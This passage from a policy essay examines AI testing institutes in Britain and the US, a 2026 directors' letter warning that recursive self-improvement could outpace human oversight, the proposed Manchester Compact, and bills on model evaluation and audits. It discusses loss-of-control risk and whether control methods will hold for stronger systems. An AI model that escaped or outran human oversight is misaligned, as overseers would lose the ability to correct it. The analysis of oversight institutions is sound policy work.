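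Britain has reasons besides testing to stay on good terms with the suppliers. Narayan announced that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. If ministers responded to a withheld model by restricting American AI companies in Britain, they might lose tools they use to defend their own systems.

In the same speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the institute to the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors. He argued that earlier laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The comparison fits the institute's expertise but overstates its power, because the factory inspectors had a legal right to enter a mill, whereas the institute has no such right to examine a model. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary"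 but did not commit to a law on access.

### What the directors told the prime minister

Seven weeks later the institute warned about AI as a whole. In a letter dated Sunday 29 November, de Zoete and the institute's other director, Nate Burnikell, briefed Burnham on the growing risks (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham's office published the four-page official copy the next afternoon (AI Security Institute, 2026).

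The directors were mainly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a stronger one, which builds the next, without human involvement. They thought this "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The business magazine Inc. Russia (2026), which summarised the letter in Russian, reports that they thought AI's role in building its successors could substantially speed up progress as early as 2027.

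They drew on the institute's three years of research, on data from OpenAI and Anthropic, and on work by independent researchers. The company data included these figures:

- In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks, under human supervision. In February the share had been less than 1%.
- More than 90% of Anthropic's research work already involved AI substantially, but the company had not yet recorded any fully autonomous process for developing a new model.
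- The average OpenAI researcher directed agents doing the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.
- In September, the agents' work at OpenAI would have cost about twice the researchers' pay, leaving out shares, if the company had paid its own public prices.

These figures show that companies have handed a lot of work to AI agents very quickly, but they show much less about how good that work is. A researcher might throw away five out of six days of agent work. Companies also don't pay the public price to run their own models. The directors acknowledged that much of the data came from the developers' internal estimates.

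The institute had better evidence of its own on hacking. It had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models since then had improved even faster. Hacking and AI research are different skills, but both involve long stretches of programming with uncertain results, so progress in one is some evidence of progress in the other.

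The warning applies even without full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and a mistake those systems miss could affect how a company trains its next model. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some, so governments may not learn what the models can do until much later. The September episode made this worse for British testers, who had trouble getting access even to a model that Anthropic had announced.

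The directors wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that the methods for keeping models in check "will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". They did not predict that the methods will fail, but the lack of evidence matters for a policy such as Barten's treaty, which needs someone to decide when the methods are no longer good enough.

Burnham read their conclusion to MPs. They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to Inc. Russia, they did not know when AI development would accelerate or by how much, and said it might be slowed by a shortage of computing power, a lack of new training data, and the difficulty AI systems have in interpreting ambiguous results.

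The warning is uncertain, but it still counts as a declaration because the institute said officially and publicly that a stated risk exists. The institute did not say that any model had crossed a threshold, or how close the danger was. Under the conditional treaty, governments would still have had to ask the institute whether AI had come "too close", because the letter does not say.

### The four guardrails and the Manchester Compact

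On 30 November Burnham took the warning to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He told them that nations must "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails. Three of these closely match worries in the directors' letter.

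| Burnham's guardrail | Related worry in the letter | Means announced so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Safety techniques may not work on stronger models | Draft standards on monitoring |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | Companies use their strongest models in private for months | Draft standards on transparency in automated research; a request to companies |
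| Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks | Companies set their own limits, which outsiders often cannot check | Draft standards on risk management; an offer of evaluations by the institute |

The fourth, broader guardrail is that the public should be able to trust that AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The institute will draft the standards, which will be voluntary, and publish details before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. His office described these plans alongside the Budget money for testing and cyber defence. The one bill it promised, on cyber security, would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours but would not make AI companies submit their models for testing.

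If every country signed the compact as Burnham outlined it, a company whose AI was improving itself faster than people could follow would have to be open about it and allow outside checks, but none of the four principles would require it to pause. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) gives the dates of the Manchester summit as 27 and 28 November 2027, almost exactly a year after the letter. If the directors are right that progress could speed up substantially in 2027, the agreement would come after the acceleration had begun. Burnham acknowledged that the world needed to move faster than that, according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global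 action* (2026).

The United States is harder to bring into an international agreement. It is a member of the G20, which works by consensus, and its companies build most of the models in question. In September, after Burnham pitched a "single set of global principles and standards" in New York, Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". He also posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, WSOC-TV reported. By late November his administration had commissioned its own report on the risks of AI, but it had given no sign of wanting an international agreement.

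Anthropic was more receptive. On the day Burnham spoke, Amodei said the company would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, though companies still choose when to slow down.

### Does the letter disprove the fear about renaming?

In February 2025 some people took the British renaming as a move away from catastrophic risks. Transformer disagreed and saw it as a refocus on them, though it also thought the government was trying to please Trump. Hogarth promised that the institute would still take "maintaining oversight and control of AGI-like systems" seriously. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most mental work. The letter settles that argument in favour of Hogarth and Transformer, because in it the institute warned the prime minister about loss of control 21 months after ministers put "security" in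 its name. The institute's directors signed the letter.

The letter is much weaker evidence about suppression. In September, Burnham had promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency and had gone to the United Nations to argue for the institute's leading role in AI safety. In October, Narayan was already calling for machines that leave human beings "in charge". The directors' warning therefore supported a policy that the prime minister had adopted two months earlier, and he asked them to publish the warning. A completely free institute would probably have published this letter, and so would one that could publish only what the prime minister liked, so the letter does little to show which kind Britain had.

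The warning caused Burnham some difficulty. He had told MPs that he did not want to be alarmist and that it was "not all doom", and a public warning strengthens the politicians who want him to regulate American developers more strictly. The institute also took some risk abroad by publishing a view close to one Trump had rejected, weeks after the White House had restored its access. But the directors did not accuse any American company of building a dangerous model, and the companies had supplied much of the directors' data.

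De Zoete's September letter may be better evidence of candour than the November one. In it, he told a parliamentary committee that his testers did not have access to Mythos 5.1, at a time when the Cabinet Office was emphasising how closely the institute worked with Anthropic. The admission was mild and came with reassurances, but it did not help the government.

In February 2025 Politico, quoted in Transformer, noticed that the institute's website had also dropped "public accountability" as a reason for evaluating models and replaced it with keeping the public "safe and secure". The handling of the November letter fits the new wording. The directors addressed their warning to the prime minister, and the public saw it because he chose to release it. No law required him to publish it, answer it or act on it.

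If a prime minister disliked a warning, Parliament would be the natural place to take it, but its committees have had trouble reaching the institute. The Business and Trade Committee asked for a meeting in July 2026, and on 7 September its chair, Byrne, complained to de Zoete that the request had not been confirmed until that week. The summer and the reorganisation of departments may explain the delay, since the institute had just moved to the Cabinet Office. Burnham published the directors' warning to him the day after it was dated.

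## How other official bodies fared, and the protections proposed

Another prime minister could have kept the directors' letter private. The usual remedy is an act of the legislature that fixes a body's tasks, protects its head or requires it to publish. Some official bodies are already covered by such laws, and governments have recently disliked what three of them had to report.

### The American jobs figures

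The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the country's monthly employment figures. The Senate confirms the bureau's commissioner for a four-year term, but the statute says "unless sooner removed", so a president can end the term early without a reason. Government rules fix the release dates in advance and keep political officials out of the calculations.

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and claimed without evidence that she had rigged the numbers. Career staff, not the commissioner, calculate the estimates from surveys of employers and revise them as late answers arrive. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, called the dismissal groundless.

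The next jobs report came out on schedule five weeks later and was worse. Employers had added 22,000 jobs in August, and the revised figure for June was a loss of 13,000, the first monthly loss since 2020. Days later, the bureau estimated that the economy had created 911,000 fewer jobs in the year to March 2025 than previously reported. The law had not protected McEntarfer, but the bureau kept publishing bad news without her. Many people produce the figures by a published method, and banks would notice a missing release.

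### The climate assessment

The Global Change Research Act of 1990 requires the US government to report to the president and Congress, at least every four years, on how climate change affects the country. This report is called the National Climate Assessment. The people who write it are mostly volunteers, and the act does not protect them. The first Trump administration met the reporting requirement in 2018 by releasing the main volume on the day after Thanksgiving, when few people follow the news. Trump said he did not believe its findings on the economy.

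In April 2025 his second administration cancelled the contract for the staff who supported the assessment. It then dismissed nearly 400 authors who were preparing the sixth edition, telling them it was reconsidering the report's scope. By July the official website with the earlier editions was offline, though copies survive elsewhere.

The fifth assessment appeared in November 2023, so the sixth is due by November 2027. The administration could still meet the deadline with a report by authors it prefers. If it misses the deadline, opponents can sue, as environmental groups did when George W. Bush's administration failed to produce the assessment due in 2004. A federal judge ordered publication in 2007, and the government complied in May 2008, about three and a half years late. AI companies replace their best models every few months, so a warning about one of them would be of little use if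 a court took years to force its publication.

### The British budget forecasts

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has the strongest protection of the three. A 2011 act requires it to publish at least two economic forecasts each financial year and gives it "complete discretion" over how it does so. The chancellor needs the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss the OBR's chair.

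In September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, the chancellor under Liz Truss, announced £45 billion of tax cuts without an OBR forecast. The OBR had offered to prepare one, but the act let him choose when to ask. The pound fell to a record low against the dollar, and the Bank of England had to buy government bonds to stabilise pension funds. Kwarteng lost his job within three weeks. Parliament changed the law in 2024, and the OBR must now assess any very large package of tax or spending measures even if the chancellor does not ask.

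In November 2025 the OBR also published a letter setting out what it had told the Treasury before that month's Budget. The letter embarrassed the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, who had given a gloomier impression of the forecasts. The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned three days later over a separate mistake, in which his office put its Budget forecast online before Reeves gave her speech.

| Body | Legal protection | Pressure | Did publication continue? |
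|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Four-year term, "unless sooner removed"; fixed release dates | Trump dismissed the commissioner | Yes, with worse figures |
| National Climate Assessment | Duty to report every four years | The administration dismissed the authors | Not yet tested; next deadline is November 2027 |
| Office for Budget Responsibility | Duty to publish; Parliament's consent to dismiss the chair | A chancellor went ahead without a forecast | Yes, after a gap that markets noticed |

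### What three cases can carry

Three cases cannot show how often legal protection works. Even if it had worked in all three and they were a random sample, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. They are also not a random sample, since all three made the news, which quiet suppression usually does not, and two involve the same president.

An AI institute is probably in a weaker position than these bodies. Outsiders can check much of what these bodies publish against private firms' payroll data or universities' climate records, but nobody outside a company can check a finding about its unreleased model without the company's help.

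These cases show that a president can dismiss the head of a statistical agency without stopping its statistics, and that a government can satisfy the letter of a duty while avoiding its purpose. They also suggest that a fixed timetable matters as much as a protected post. When Kwarteng skipped the forecast, investors knew at once that it was missing. The US center had no deadline to miss when it went 17 months without publishing a report on an American model.

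### Two bills to put the US center into law

Four senators introduced the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act on 26 February 2026, according to MeriTalk. The Senate commerce committee had approved an earlier version by voice vote in 2024. The new version went to the same committee, and there seems to have been no vote on it since.

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would establish the center inside NIST with a mission to help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices". The bill would bring back work on labelling AI-generated content, which Lutnick's task list left out. It would also give the center other tasks, such as listing the occupations in which people most need AI training. The center would assess AI systems using public or volunteered information, so its access would be no better than it is now.

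The AI Security and Innovation Act has got further. It was introduced on 18 June and the House science committee approved it on 25 June, according to AIP's bill tracker entry, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the vote was unanimous. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice what Congress gave the center for 2026. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a procedural rule that stops bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the House appropriations committee, currently $20 million.

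The details matter more than the money. The text of 16 June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), has several provisions that would help an honest tester:

- The director must evaluate frontier systems developed in the United States as well as those of foreign adversaries.
- The director may publish any of these evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate", so the decision would not formally belong to the White House.
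- The director may send assessments straight to the National Security Council, and must have a seat in any White House process on AI policy.
- The Commerce Secretary must report to Congress every year on new AI capabilities that could affect national security, including ones the director expects in the coming years.

The yearly report is the closest either bill comes to the OBR's timetable, although the secretary would send it to two committees and could soften it first. Lutnick's present instructions do not specifically require the center to evaluate American models for hidden behavior, but this bill's duty to evaluate American models is broad enough to cover that. Neither bill names loss of control among the center's main subjects.

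Other provisions would weaken a warning. The director would have no fixed term, so the White House could again remove one after four days. Nobody could publish information supplied by a developer without that developer's consent. The center's own scores are arguably not information from the developer, but a company could argue that the model it lent was. No federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the company's related activities, so a finding would be a poor trigger for a halt. The whole section would expire after five years.

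Even so, establishing the center by statute would settle its name. Trump's order on the term "Super Intelligence" exempts terms fixed by statute, so an agency could not have renamed a center named in statute to comply with it. The House drafters called the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation but left "Standards" in the line for the table of contents.

### Licensed auditors

The most ambitious American plan began as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would have given the center $100 million a year, moved it out of NIST but kept it in the Commerce Department, and put it in charge of licensing private organisations to audit AI companies. According to Transformer, companies would have had to hire a licensed auditor but would not have had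 to follow the auditor's recommendations.

According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so its authors split it up. By mid-September, none of the parts the science committee approved had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped to combine the pieces for a vote in December. The draft's least popular provision would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models.

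The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, again proposed auditors. According to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026), the bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the highest threshold in the earlier treaty proposals. The largest developers would have to retain verifiers licensed by an under secretary of commerce. Obernolte's bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

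That power would let someone respond, which the bills about the center do not. But the secretary could decline to use it, and the word "imminent" leaves little room for early action. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to press companies to fix weaknesses sooner. The government could also revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved poor, which is sensible, but an under secretary who answers to the president could use the threat of revocation against a verifier whose work was inconvenient.

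In December, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, the subject of the British directors' letter. Any bill that does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a Trump veto.

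MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports on a newer bill, the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November. The bill would make developers give the NSA their strongest models at least 30 days before release. Companies would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Because the NSA is an intelligence agency, the public would probably hear little of what it found.

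### The clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that companies now choose the outside firms that test their models. An auditor who wants to be hired again therefore has a reason to be lenient. The paper proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. The government would oversee the auditing firms.

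The federation prefers this to a stronger government tester partly because of recent Supreme Court decisions. *Loper Bright* (2024) ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* arose from Trump's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The federation expects these rulings to erode neutral oversight by independent agencies. If the federation is right, Congress may not be able to give the head of the US center the kind of protection the OBR's chair has.

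A clearinghouse would also be exposed to political pressure, so the plan would protect better against companies than against presidents. American company auditors already answer to a board under government oversight, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and its chair left in July 2025 after the new head of the Securities and Exchange Commission asked her to go. A company that expected a bad result could also decline to opt in.

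| Proposal | Permission to study the risk | Access to models | Competent finding | Freedom to publish | Someone who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Lists the center's tasks, mainly on security | Public or volunteered information | Shared testbeds | Tools and guidelines | No; its mission is voluntary practice |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Requires evaluation of American models | Voluntary agreements | $20 million a year; up to 15 specialist hires | Director may publish, but developers control their information | No; governments may not regulate with the information |
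| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk | The largest developers must retain verifiers | Revocable licences | Developers publish their own safety frameworks | Commerce Secretary may act if danger is imminent |
| American AI Security Act | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological threats | Compulsory, for 30 to 60 days | The NSA's expertise | Doubtful, with an intelligence agency in charge | Release generally depends on the NSA's recommendations |
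| Federation's clearinghouse | Set by audit standards | Companies opt in | Accredited auditors | Auditors do not owe the job to the developer | Oversight of auditors |

No proposal meets all five conditions. The bills that protect the center keep its access to models voluntary, and the bill that makes access compulsory grants it to an agency that seldom publishes.

### The British proposals

The British government has not published a bill, so there is less to examine. In November 2024, three months before he renamed the institute, Kyle said legislation would turn it into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. His government had not passed that legislation by the time Burnham's government replaced it.

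In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the committee was responding to the "scale and seriousness" of AI's threats to human rights. Such a regulator could provide the duty to respond that the institute lacks, and a human rights committee would presumably also want someone to take up the bias work that Kyle excluded. The proposal would do less to protect the institute itself, which could remain an ordinary part of a government department alongside a new regulator. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had meanwhile introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. It was due for debate on 13 November, but the Mondaq article described it as unlikely to progress without government support.

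Another proposal is to reduce the need for early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that access took 17 days to restore after the White House interrupted it. They propose that the institute help build a British industry of AI testers by developing Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, and by setting requirements that an accreditation service could use to certify firms. They also propose that it research how to verify other countries' promises about AI.

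More private testers would mean more people who could warn of dangers. But the government thinks the private testing industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, and an institute charged with helping it grow would have something to lose if British-certified tests were found to have missed a danger. The American center already has a similar conflict of interest because it promotes American technology abroad.

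### Could other countries' institutes speak instead?

If one government silences its testers, testers in another country might still speak out. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Its first joint exercise tested Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta that any member could download.

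In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name fits the network's work, which was mostly about how to test models and compare results. It also suited the US government, which had dropped "safety" from the name of its own center six months earlier. The network had no power to declare a risk under either name, so the change removed no safeguard, but it does make the network sound less like a body that would issue a joint warning.

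The invented example of 2,000 models shows when extra institutes help. A reader who thinks an institute is equally likely to be free to warn or muzzled should put the chance that a model is dangerous at 6.4% if the institute gives no warning about it. Now suppose three such institutes test every model and make mistakes independently.

| Institutes testing each model | Who can silence them | Chance that a model with no warning is dangerous |
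|---|---|---|
| One | Its own government | 6.4% |
| Three | Three separate governments | 2.5% |
| Three | One government, all at once | 5.7% |

Silence from three institutes that may not be free to warn, but answer to different governments, is almost as reassuring as silence from one that is certainly free, for which the figure is 2.3%. If one government controls access for all three, the extra two add very little. The calculation overstates the benefit of extra institutes, because those that share methods will miss some of the same dangers, and several, including the American one, already use Inspect. Three institutes would also raise more false alarms than one.

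For unreleased models, the last row of the table is closer to the real position. In August 2026 Narayan said that Britain's early access was "really, really unique" and that only the United States shared it, according to ITPro. So only two of the network's members regularly saw the strongest models before release, and the White House could restrict access for both. After release, the other members can test whatever the public can use, though usually with the safeguards on.

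The European Union is a partial exception. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which let it demand access to a model for evaluation and fine a company that refuses. This gives it a legal right that neither institute has, but only over models on the European market. It could not demand access to a model that a company kept off that market, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

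### The case against independence

Some people would rather keep testers close to ministers, and they have good arguments. A declaration that stopped AI development could eliminate thousands of jobs and alter the balance of military power. Voters can remove a prime minister who gets that decision wrong, but not a laboratory director. Independence would also protect a director who was mistaken, or who had come to share the outlook of the companies where the staff used to work.

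Trust is another reason, because companies share their unreleased models on the understanding that the results stay confidential. The House bill would make that confidentiality law. Testers outside government may also have access to less information. Josh Gottheimer, the New Jersey Democrat behind the American AI Security Act, argues that private testing organisations lack the security clearances to replace government reviews.

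Being close to government can also give an institute influence. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and in Transformer's view the institute has more influence across government than its American counterpart. An arm's-length body might lose that kind of access to the prime minister. The OBR can manage without it because bond investors punish a chancellor who ignores its forecasts, but no market puts similar pressure on ministers who ignore an AI institute.

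These objections apply more strongly to giving testers the final decision than to letting them publish what they found. British law already separates the two jobs for the public finances. The OBR must forecast the effects of the government's policies and may not examine alternatives, while the chancellor decides what to do. The Climate Change Act of 2008 goes further, because ministers must publish a response to the independent Climate Change Committee's annual report to Parliament on progress in cutting emissions, even if they reject the committee's advice.
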